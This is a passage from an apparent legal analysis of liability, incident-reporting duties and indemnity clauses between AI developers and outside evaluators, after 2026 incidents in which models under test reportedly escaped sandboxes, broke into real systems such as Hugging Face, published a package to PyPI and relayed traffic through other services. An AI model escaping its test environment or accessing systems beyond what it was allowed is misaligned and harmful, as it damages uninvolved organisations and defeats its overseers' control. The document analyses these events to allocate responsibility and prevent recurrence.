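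Commentators disagree about whether the law excludes tests like OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it expressly does. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Their reading seems closer to the wording, but it made no difference in this case because the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

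New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they are likely to miss the same events. New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

The EU's rules may apply more broadly. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice covers a model's whole lifecycle and adds deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exempts an unreleased model, although the argument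 is weaker if release is imminent.

Data-breach laws apply whether the intruder was a person, a released model or a prototype. They mainly bind the organisation whose data the intruder reached, so a developer's warning may start that organisation's reporting deadline. If one of the organisations that Anthropic notified on 27 July had learned that day of a reportable breach under the GDPR, it would have had until 30 July to tell its regulator. That would have been very difficult without knowing which records the model had seen, which is another reason to include the times, addresses and data involved in the first notice.

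None of the AI laws in the table requires an outside evaluator to report. Unless the contract requires notice, an evaluator could find an incident and leave the developer unaware that it has anything to report. The suggested deadlines of 4 and 24 hours should leave the developer enough time to meet even the two-day limit in the EU code.

The contract should also let either party report to the authorities without the other's consent. This matters particularly for the evaluator's staff, because the amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections.

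The legal deadlines may well change during a long contract. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the state released recommendations that would expand incident reporting (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law. The notice clause should therefore refer to reporting laws as they stand on the day of the incident and require the evaluator to supply any information the developer needs to comply.

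## Who is liable to outsiders harmed by a model under test?

The contract between the client and the evaluator cannot limit what an outsider may claim. In the earlier example of the damaged hospital database, the hospital can claim its full $3 million loss from either company, whatever the liability cap. The contract only determines how the two companies divide that loss afterwards.

The contract may still help the hospital as evidence. For example, the hospital could use the contract and the evaluator's log to show that the evaluator promised to test every route to the internet before each run but skipped the test. A vaguer contract would offer little protection, because the hospital could argue that running such a model without agreed checks was careless.

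Courts have decided very little about harm caused by AI agents. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). Most of what follows therefore applies older rules to this new kind of harm.

### Negligence

An outsider's most obvious claim is negligence. The outsider has to show that the defendant owed it a duty to take care, failed to take care, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

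Courts find a duty more readily when the defendant created the danger. Running a model that can hack, without its usual safeguards, seems a good example, and both the developer and the evaluator take part. The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a claim. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, such as sales lost while a website is down. It is unsettled whether deleted records count as damaged property. A patient injured because a model disabled hospital equipment would have a much stronger claim than a shop that lost a day's trade.

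The harm must also have been foreseeable, although the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In July 2026 OpenAI could call the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented", but no developer can easily say that now. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who argues that only the first company could claim not to have known what its models might do. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the models in AISI's tests began going out of scope on 25 July. Anyone harmed by those tests could argue that AISI had four days to reconsider its open internet connection.

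Companies cannot safely assume that incidents before July were unforeseeable. OpenAI's staff had noticed unexpected internet access in late May, and Anthropic's system cards had already described reckless behaviour. A court would look at what each company knew, including internal warnings it never disclosed. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, calls the incidents closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that a jury may treat a model's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

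To prove causation, an outsider usually has to show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Anthropic has made this easier by accepting that either isolation or its usual safeguards would have prevented its incidents. That helps claims against whoever left the connection open and against whoever removed the safeguards, since both failures can be causes of the same loss.

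Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" probably covers evaluators as well as developers. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else. They can also argue that the outsider was careless, which may reduce the damages. Irregular has already criticised the security of one real website.

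### Claims over personal data

If a model copies personal data, the people the data describes may have claims of their own. Under the GDPR, they can seek compensation for financial loss or distress from an organisation that broke the rules when handling their data. They must prove actual harm, though it need not be serious.

The GDPR's main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The developer can argue that it never decided to collect an outsider's customer records, but that argument weakens once it knowingly stores transcripts containing them. It needs the transcripts to investigate and to warn the outsider, so the sensible course is to keep them, restrict who can read them and record the reason for keeping them.

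The organisation that the model broke into may also face claims. In California, customers can sue a larger business whose poor security exposed certain unencrypted data, and can recover roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss. If a break-in exposed the data of 300 customers, the business could owe $30,000 to $240,000. It would then probably try to recover that money and its repair costs from the developer and the evaluator.

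### Hacking laws and a model that nobody told to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US hacking law. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could easily show that access was unauthorised in the 2026 incidents, because the owners of the systems had not consented to it. Intent is much harder to show. A model cannot be a defendant, and a company normally has an intention only through the people who act for it. The engineers who started Irregular's tests wanted the model to attack a fictional company on a simulated network.

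Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison fairly describes the conduct. But an employer can be guilty of an employee's crime because the employee is a person who can form criminal intent, and no US court appears to have treated a model that way.

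Former prosecutors disagree about what existing law covers. Leonard Bailey, who led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it stands. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports a similar view from Kiran Raj, another former official, who thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, once a cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. However, the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access.

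Kajunju argues that after several incidents, the next one is at least "knowing". This seems to read the CFAA too broadly, since knowing that models sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular model is breaking in. The argument would be much stronger against someone who watched a break-in and let it continue. A clear duty to stop the run therefore also protects the evaluator's own staff.

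Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA too, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They still have to prove a violation, including intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, and a developer would point to that exclusion.

California's hacking law is broader and covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (roughly, suspecting the truth and avoiding finding out). It cites OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set tasks that the agents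 could not solve as intended.

LASST also invokes section 1714.46, but that section only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew. Its best evidence may be that OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, after taking the compromised package service offline on 5 July, according to the summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand what had happened, which would suggest carelessness more than knowledge.

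In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same problem. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, but an engineer who tells a model to hack something, believing that the only target is a simulation, also believes that the access is authorised. More serious offences cover people who are reckless about the damage they cause, but these also require knowledge that the act was unauthorised. Even AISI's staff, who opened the internet connection on purpose, did so only for downloading tools.

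Congress may change the US rule. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The definition of an operator in any such law would matter to evaluators, because in many tests the evaluator operates the agent and the developer only supplies the model.

### A client can authorise tests only of what it controls

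Penetration testers rely on the owner's written permission because their work would be a crime without it. The permission gives them little protection if the person who signed it did not control the target.

In September 2019 two employees of the security firm Coalfire, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security. The men set off an alarm, waited for the police and showed a letter of authorisation, which deputies confirmed by phone. The county sheriff then arrived and had them arrested because the building belonged to the county, which had not agreed to the test.

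Prosecutors first charged DeMercurio and Wynn with burglary, then reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. The two testers sued the county and the sheriff. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. A phone call to the county beforehand might have avoided the dispute, which lasted more than six years.

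An AI evaluator probably faces less criminal risk than Coalfire's testers did, because the testers meant to enter the courthouse, whereas Irregular's staff never meant to enter a real company's website. But the evaluator is in a worse position on authorisation. The testers at least had a letter from a public body that used the building, whereas no document from Anthropic or OpenAI could have authorised the models' break-ins.

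The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research might also protect evaluators. It covers only work designed to avoid harming the public, which would be difficult to show if nobody had checked whether the sandbox was connected to the internet. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop an outsider from suing.

### When both companies are at fault

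Suppose a court assigns 60% of the blame for the hospital's $3 million loss to the evaluator, which left the connection open, and 40% to the developer, which wrote a misleading prompt. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the whole $3 million from either company. If the developer pays it all, it can bring a contribution claim against the evaluator for $1.8 million.

If the evaluator has only $500,000, the developer recovers that much and bears the other $2.5 million, although it was less to blame. If each company instead owed only its own share, the hospital would receive $1.2 million from the developer and $500,000 from the evaluator, and would bear the remaining $1.3 million itself. Joint liability therefore makes the richer defendant bear the risk that the other cannot pay. For that reason, an outsider will usually pursue the developer first, even if the evaluator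 made the worse mistake.

Under English law, parties who cause the same damage are jointly liable for it. US rules vary by state. In California, for example, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but owe only their own share of damages for harms such as pain and distress. The client and the evaluator can agree an indemnity that replaces the court's division of liability between them with their own.

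The rules are harder to apply when several developers' models attack the same system, as happened to the real domain in Irregular's tests. If one model copied the data and another deleted it, each developer is responsible for the damage its own model did. Sometimes nobody can tell which model did what. In a 1948 case where two hunters had fired carelessly but only one had hit the victim, California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not fired the shot that hit. An outsider could ask a court to treat two developers the same way, but the outsider would first have to show that both had been careless. The evaluator's logs might be the only way to establish which model caused the damage.

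### The case for liability without fault

Because fault can be so hard to prove, some people favor strict liability, which makes a person pay for harm even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many places for anyone it hurts, regardless of the precautions taken. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti also compared the models to tigers when he spoke to Tucker, but he blamed the owner for failing to lock the cage, which is negligence. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay even if the cage had been locked.

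The strongest reason to apply strict liability to evaluations is that outsiders have so little information. The developer and the evaluator hold the transcripts, logs and expertise, while the outsider may not even know that a test took place. Under strict liability, the outsider would not have to show which check somebody missed. The rule would also cover a model's escape through an unknown software flaw, where perhaps nobody was careless but the outsider still has to pay for the clean-up.

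The other main argument concerns incentives. According to Uren, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the technology's creators liable for it. Bessent opposed the liability exemptions he said developers wanted. His reasoning extends to liability without fault, though he may not have meant that. A company that pays for every escape has a reason to look for precautions that no standard yet requires. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), similarly objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

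Kahn lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The first is serious for the largest losses, since no rule can make a company pay more than it has. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The other two objections are much weaker here because they mainly concern models that other people are already using, whereas a developer still controls who has an unreleased model and which safeguards are on.

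Strict liability might lead a small evaluator to stop testing models for dangers before release, since one unlucky run could bankrupt it even if it was not at fault. A legislature could address this by making only the developer strictly liable and leaving the evaluator liable for negligence. The developer profits from the model, decides whether to remove its safeguards and can usually pay more. It could then hold a careless evaluator liable under their contract.

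US courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. An outsider could argue that testing a hacking model without safeguards is one of them. But the rule traditionally deals with physical harm, and no court appears to have extended it to an AI evaluation.

### Could the EU's new product liability rules apply?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the summer's incidents. It will probably have a limited effect on future tests.

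Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of a break-in, but a person might have a claim if a model had deleted their family photographs.

A manufacturer also has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer that tests an unreleased model on its own network has a good argument that it has done neither. The argument is weaker if it gives the model to an outside evaluator in the EU, because placing on the market includes a first supply, even a free one, for use in the course of a commercial activity, and putting into service means a first use in such an activity. The developer can reply that supplying a model for testing is not supplying it to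 the market. That seems the more natural reading, but courts have yet to decide.

The directive is more likely to apply when a company tests a model that is already on sale. Even then, a developer that switched off the safeguards for the test could argue that the version that caused the harm was never on the market. If the directive applies, no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

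### Lawsuits and investigations up to early December 2026

Three lawsuits have followed from the incidents, all of them in San Francisco Superior Court.

| Filed in 2026 | Who is suing | Defendants | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI | Unfair competition, relying on California's hacking law | Court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court orders restricting the companies' conduct |
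| 16 November | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Changed business practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits |

None of these claimants owns a system that a model broke into, and none is seeking compensation for the owners. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST told WIRED it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

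Bonta does not have that problem, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC described the case as apparently the first by a US state over the incident. Florida had asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, but in a lawsuit it had filed in June, before the incidents became public.

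None of the three cases appears to have reached a judgment or public settlement by early December. According to Mills, no one had filed criminal charges by 13 October. FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude ordinary evaluations. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A small outsider may get more help from an October White House order than from any of the lawsuits. The order requires developers to disclose known incidents and help the affected organisations repair the damage, Kahn reports.

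None of the three suits names Irregular or any other outside evaluator as a defendant. This is limited comfort to evaluators, because the claimants mostly want to change how models are developed, which an evaluator cannot do. An outsider seeking money would have more reason to sue the firm that ran the network, and may have years to do so. English law generally allows six years for a negligence claim, and the CFAA allows two years from the act or from the discovery of the damage. Keeping logs for twelve months may be enough for an ordinary run, but both companies should keep the records of any run that touched an outsider's system until the time for claims has passed.

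## Who should indemnify whom when the model causes harm?

An indemnity lets the developer and the evaluator decide in advance which of them ends up paying an outsider's claim. In the hospital example, the evaluator has only $500,000 to put towards a $3 million loss, so the indemnity may also determine whether the evaluator stays in business. We assume for now that the developer is the client, as it usually is.

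Many AI contracts already contain an indemnity, but it rarely helps after a break-in. AI vendors commonly promise to cover customers if somebody claims that a model or its output infringes copyright. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes even these promises as heavily caveated and warns that standard indemnities do not usually cover an AI agent's actions. Fenwick, another law firm, separates copyright claims from claims over harmful or defamatory output. The hospital's complaint is that the model damaged its database, which fits neither category. The developer and the evaluator therefore need an indemnity that specifically covers damage the model does to other organizations' systems.

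### Four ways to divide the losses

Developers will usually want the evaluator to indemnify them for any failure of the evaluation environment. The evaluator runs the firewall and can check the network, and an indemnity gives it a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's view that none of its four incidents would have happened in an isolated environment also supports this arrangement. However, one fault may leave an evaluator owing several developers at once, as could have happened to Irregular. If four developers each faced a $3 million claim, an evaluator with $500,000 could pay about 4% of the total.

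Evaluators would prefer the developer to indemnify them for any harm the model causes. The developer trained the model, decided which safeguards to remove and will profit from its release, while the evaluator is testing it because nobody yet knows what it can do. Similarly, the company sponsoring a clinical trial typically covers the site that runs it against claims arising from the product or the trial protocol (Cobb, 2026, *What Clinical Trial Sites Should Know About Insurance and Indemnification*). Under the UK's *Model Clinical Trial Agreement*, the sponsor indemnifies the site when a participant claims for personal injury.

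California restricts many indemnities in building contracts, but it lets a large, self-insured owner cover an inspecting engineer's liability for negligence above $250,000, according to James (2025), in *California Civil Code Indemnity Statutes*. An AI evaluator is in a similar position, since a mistake during a fairly cheap inspection could cause a loss far larger than the fee.

The main objection is that an evaluator with full cover has less reason to check its firewall. Trial sponsors therefore exclude the site's negligence and any departure from the protocol. But those are the allegations a site is most likely to face, as Cobb points out, so the site may have no cover when it needs it. An evaluator that left a connection open would have the same problem.

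One compromise is for each company to cover harm caused by what it controls. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, published by the law firm Morgan Lewis in September 2026, recommends placing risk on whoever is best able to understand, control and reduce it. The paper is about vendors that use AI to produce software or reports, not about evaluators. It makes the vendor responsible for producing what it promised, and the customer responsible for the data and instructions it supplies and for any safeguard it agreed to perform. In an evaluation, the evaluator would cover the network and the scenario, and the developer would cover the prompt and what it disclosed about the model. Companies with similar bargaining power are likely to find this fair, especially if they have already listed who owns each isolation task, but it works less well when several controls fail together.

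Finally, each company could bear its own losses, whoever is at fault. Offshore oil and gas companies often use this arrangement, known as "knock-for-knock". Clifford Chance's *Offshore Decommissioning Contracts* (2023) describes it as "loss lies where it falls". The operator pays for damage to its own property even if the contractor caused it, and the contractor pays for damage to its own property even if the operator caused it. Each side's "group" can also include its subcontractors and affiliates, according to Bracewell (2022). After a failed evaluation, the developer would bear the cost of its delayed launch and the evaluator would pay to rebuild its own systems.

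This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to prove fault, so engineers can compare logs without giving the other side grounds for a claim. It would suit companies that expect to keep working together, and small evaluators in particular, because the developer's own losses will usually be larger. But the hospital belongs to neither group. Offshore Engineer's *Knock-for-knock clauses may not always be what they seem* notes that these clauses normally also settle which party bears specific liabilities toward outsiders, such as liability for pollution. If an evaluation contract omitted that part, the companies could still argue over the $3 million.

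### Applying the designs to three kinds of incident

Suppose the evaluator runs the network and builds the scenario, while the developer writes the prompt. In the matching-name case, suppose also that both companies had approved internet access, so the open connection is not itself a fault. The table shows who would ultimately pay for an outsider's claim.

| Design | Connection left open by mistake | Escape through an unknown flaw | Fictional target shares a real company's name |
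|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator covers failures of the environment | Evaluator | No clear answer if the environment matched its agreed description | Evaluator if "environment" includes the scenario; no clear answer if it means only the network |
| Developer covers whatever the model does | Developer, unless the clause excludes the evaluator's negligence | Developer | Developer, unless the clause excludes the evaluator's negligence |
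| Each covers what it controls | Evaluator for the connection; no answer on how much to blame the prompt or the model | No answer, because neither company controlled the flaw | Evaluator, which chose the name; no clear answer if the developer approved it |
| Each bears its own losses | No answer without a separate rule for outsiders | No answer without a separate rule for outsiders | No answer without a separate rule for outsiders |

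Making the developer cover all losses leaves the fewest gaps, but it gives the evaluator the least reason to work carefully. Making each party cover losses from the risks it controls encourages more care, so it seems the better starting point if the parties add a rule for losses that neither could have prevented. The developer should normally cover those losses, for much the same reasons that favour making only the developer strictly liable.

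The parties should define an "unknown flaw" narrowly, because warning signs can appear before the harm. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen them weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator that sees an unexplained connection and keeps running the model should lose the benefit of this rule, even if nobody has yet identified the flaw behind it.

The contract should treat the matching name similarly. The evaluator should pay if it skipped an agreed check or missed a domain that the check should have found. If somebody registered the domain after the last agreed check, neither company was careless, and the developer should cover the loss.

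### Why "harm caused by the model" is a poor trigger

A simple indemnity might require the developer to pay for "harm caused by the model", but most incidents have several causes. In August, Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents on a failure of operational security, its models' behaviour and the way the evaluations were set up. Under such an indemnity, the evaluator could reasonably argue that the model caused the harm by attacking a real system, and the developer could reasonably reply that the evaluator caused it by leaving the connection open.

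The first explanation may also change, as Anthropic's did between July and September. An evaluator that had paid the hospital in August would then have wanted some of its money back.

Important facts can remain in dispute even longer. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, was still asking Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the evaluation environment's network logs. The answer could considerably change each company's share of the blame.

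How much an indemnity covers also depends on the words that link the loss to its cause. "Arising out of the model's actions" is usually broader than "caused by the model's actions", while "to the extent caused by" normally limits each side to its own share. In the hospital example, this wording could decide whether a company that was 40% to blame pays $1.2 million or $3 million.

An evaluator that wants to be indemnified for its own mistakes needs an express clause in the contract. Tennessee courts require "clear and unequivocal terms", according to Baker Donelson's *Indemnification Clauses in Commercial Contracts (TN)*. California courts take a similar approach, partly because the company receiving the indemnity may have used its bargaining power to shift the cost of its own fault. In an evaluation the developer often has more power, so an evaluator may feel that this reason doesn't fit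 its situation, but it should still expect a court to apply the rule.

> The clause could read, "The Developer's indemnity applies even if the Evaluator's negligence contributed to the loss, except to the extent that the Evaluator failed to perform a task listed in Schedule 2."

### Paying for the response before anyone knows the cause

The parties can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding separately who pays first and who bears the final cost. An event that anyone can see in the logs triggers the first payment, and the parties later divide the cost by fault.

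> An illustrative trigger clause reads, "An Outside Event occurs when, during or as a result of a run under this Agreement, the Model connects to, sends data to or changes any system outside the Scope. The Developer shall then advance all reasonable Response Costs, whoever is at fault."

Under this clause, nobody has to decide what the model believed or whether the prompt misled it. When Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the upload itself would have triggered the clause, and the cost of helping the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package would have counted as a result of the upload. A trivial contact would also trigger the clause, but it would normally cost little to deal with. The parties could each bear their own very small losses, perhaps those below $10,000, to avoid spending more on dividing the cost than on responding to the event.

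Cobb describes an indemnity as a promise to pay, not a payment, because money usually moves only after a lawsuit and often an argument about fault. Some clinical trial agreements therefore include a separate promise to pay immediately for an injured participant's medical care, which is a useful model for evaluation contracts. Under Indiana University's *Letter of Agreement Template 2023* (2023), the sponsor pays reasonable costs of diagnosis and treatment unless the institution caused the injury by departing from the study. An evaluation contract should apply that kind of exclusion only when the companies make the final division of costs. Otherwise they may spend the first week arguing about fault while the hospital's database is still down.

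Suppose the first month's response costs $400,000, with $250,000 for investigators, $50,000 for notifying people and $100,000 for urgent repairs. The developer advances the full amount. An independent expert later finds the evaluator 60% to blame, so the evaluator repays $240,000, subject to any liability cap. If the expert had first put the evaluator's share at 90% and then revised it to 60% after new evidence, the developer would return $120,000 of the $360,000 the evaluator had repaid.

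The expert needs a deadline, and ninety days might be enough for a first decision, with a right to reopen it within a year if important new evidence appears. The expert should start from the list of isolation tasks and ask who failed to perform which one, because general arguments about who caused an incident are hard to settle. This also requires good records. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, advises customers to make suppliers keep logs of an AI agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but the expert should not take that reasoning at face value.

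Developers may fairly object that they are lending money to a firm that might never repay it, but a developer that is jointly liable already runs much the same risk. It can reduce that risk by deducting repayments from future fees. Evaluators may worry that they will have to pay for the most expensive investigators the developer can find. The contract can require the evaluator's approval for spending above an agreed budget, except for urgent work to stop further harm.

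### Which losses should the indemnity cover?

Many indemnities cover only third-party claims. Such an indemnity would have been of limited use in the 2026 incidents, because developers had to investigate and warn the people affected, but no owner of an affected system appears to have sued. The indemnity should therefore cover four kinds of loss.

Outsiders' claims include damages, reasonable settlements and legal costs. James explains that, by default in California, a company with an indemnity against "liability" can recover as soon as it becomes liable, but one with an indemnity against "damages" or "costs" has to pay first. A small evaluator with $500,000 could not pay the hospital $3 million and then wait to be reimbursed, so its indemnity needs to include the word "liability".

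Forensic work includes finding out what the model did, which may have affected far more than the obvious victim. OpenAI found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The models used one to store data and another to relay their traffic, and only read information in the other two. Each service still needed a warning. The indemnity should cover a reasonable search for other victims, even if it finds none.

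Notification costs cover tracing and warning the affected organisations, and helping them notify their own customers and regulators. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that AI vendors give a separate indemnity for the costs of a data breach. A separate indemnity is also useful in evaluations, because a company may have to spend this money long before anyone proves a claim.

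Repair covers restoring data, replacing stolen credentials and removing anything the model left behind. The indemnity should expressly include reasonable help that a company gives voluntarily. Otherwise the other side could argue that the hospital had no legal right to the money, and a company that helped quickly would be worse off than one that waited for a lawsuit. Repair does not include the cost of repeating the evaluation, because the client can recover that through the evaluator's warranty.

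### Who controls the defence?

A promise to defend someone can cost more than a promise to reimburse them. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a California Supreme Court case, homeowners sued a builder and its suppliers over defects that included leaking windows. A jury found that the window manufacturer had not been negligent, but the manufacturer still had to pay $131,274 towards the builder's legal costs because it had promised in its contract to defend the builder against such claims. The court held that this duty began when the homeowners made their claims, so it could not depend on the outcome.

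An evaluator that promises to "defend" the developer against any claim about the environment could likewise pay for years of litigation even if its environment turns out to have been sound. A safer promise would be to reimburse a share of reasonable defence costs once the parties know who was at fault. California law already limits architects' and engineers' responsibility for defence costs to their percentage of fault. A small evaluator also needs help with its own defence costs, because it may be unable to pay its lawyers until fault is decided. The developer can advance those costs under the same arrangement as the response costs.

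The company that pays for the defence normally wants to control it, which is reasonable because it will also pay if the defence fails. However, the two companies may have opposing interests. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer's best argument might be that the evaluator left the connection open, and a lawyer for both companies could hardly argue that. Indiana University's template allows the institution to hire separate lawyers at its own expense, but in an evaluation, the paying company should cover separate lawyers where there is a real conflict.

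The companies could also agree not to bring claims against each other until the hospital's claim is over, and to suspend the time limits for bringing them. They would then be less likely to help the hospital prove its case by publicly blaming each other.

If the contract does not cover these matters, the law may. Under section 2778 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a company that refuses a request to defend is bound by a result that the other side suffered in good faith. If the company had no reasonable notice of the case, or was not allowed to control the defence, the judgment is only presumptive evidence against it, and it can try to show that the other side should not have lost. Cobb recommends that late notice reduce an indemnity only where the delay caused actual prejudice. That is sensible for evaluations too, since an engineer may spend a few days tracing an incident before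 anyone thinks of sending a formal claim.

### Settlements and warnings

Neither company should settle a claim at the other's expense without consent, and neither should refuse consent unreasonably. The contract could treat silence for ten working days as consent. Besides paying money, the developer might agree to publish the transcripts or to accept that the evaluator was careless. The evaluator should be free to refuse terms that attribute fault to it or restrict its future work, even if the developer pays the whole sum.

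Lawyers often add a ban on admissions, as Indiana University's template does. In an evaluation contract, the ban must not delay warnings. The *Model Clinical Trial Agreement* prohibits a site from telling people about certain data breaches without the sponsor's written approval. If an evaluation contract copied that term, the evaluator would have to choose between warning the hospital and keeping its indemnity. The ban should cover only statements about legal fault and leave both companies free to tell outsiders what the model did and how to stop it.

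### The duty to limit the loss

A company should not be indemnified for damage it could reasonably have prevented after the incident began. Each company should therefore have to stop the run, preserve the evidence and warn anyone at risk. If an evaluator waits three days to warn an affected hospital and the delay adds $400,000 to the damage, the evaluator should bear that amount but remain indemnified for the rest. Removing the whole indemnity would be too harsh and might discourage evaluators from admitting delays.

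This duty can be expensive, so the indemnity should also cover the reasonable cost of steps that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, an evaluator that shuts down a server because it might contain a stolen password should still be reimbursed if the password had already expired.

### What should the indemnity exclude?

Developers will want to exclude losses caused by a breach of the agreed scope. This is reasonable if the evaluator itself broke the rules, for example by opening an unapproved connection or using the model in another client's test. But if the exclusion applies whenever "the model" goes out of scope, the indemnity becomes almost worthless, because every incident it is meant to cover involves an out-of-scope action. The exclusion should apply only to the extent that deliberate or careless decisions by the evaluator's staff caused the loss.

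The evaluator needs a matching protection if the developer chooses the targets. In ITL's *Terms and Conditions* (2022), a UK security tester's form, the customer warrants that it is authorised to have the listed networks tested and indemnifies ITL if that is untrue. Whichever company supplies a real network address for a model evaluation should give the same warranty and indemnity. If a developer mistakenly lists someone else's server, the evaluator should not lose its protection because the model attacked that server as instructed.

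### Fines and deliberate wrongdoing

In California, an indemnity for a future act is void if the person doing it knows at the time that it is unlawful. According to James, an indemnity can cover a past act even if the person knew it was wrong, unless it was a felony. An evaluator could therefore recover for an engineer's careless firewall setting, but probably not for a decision to let a model continue after seeing it break into a hospital. The contract should specify who decides whether conduct was deliberate. Otherwise the developer could stop advancing money simply by alleging that it was.

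An indemnity for regulatory fines is less certain to be enforceable. The *National Law Review* guide suggests covering them only "where legally permissible", which depends on the country, the type of fine and whether the company acted deliberately. Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay another company's penalty, since the promise would weaken the punishment. If an evaluator reports an incident five days late and the developer misses a legal reporting deadline as a result, the developer could reasonably ask the evaluator to cover the fine, but it should not assume that a court would enforce this. The developer has a better chance of recovering the cost of lawyers and investigators who respond to the regulator, so the contract should list those costs separately from the fine.

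An indemnity may also give an outsider another company to sue. James summarises section 2777 of California's Civil Code as making the company that gives an indemnity jointly and severally liable to the people injured. The hospital might argue that a developer that agreed to cover the evaluator's mistakes is directly liable for them, even if the developer itself was not careless. This may change little for the developer, which was already the most likely defendant, but an evaluator that agrees to cover the developer's mistakes has more reason to worry.

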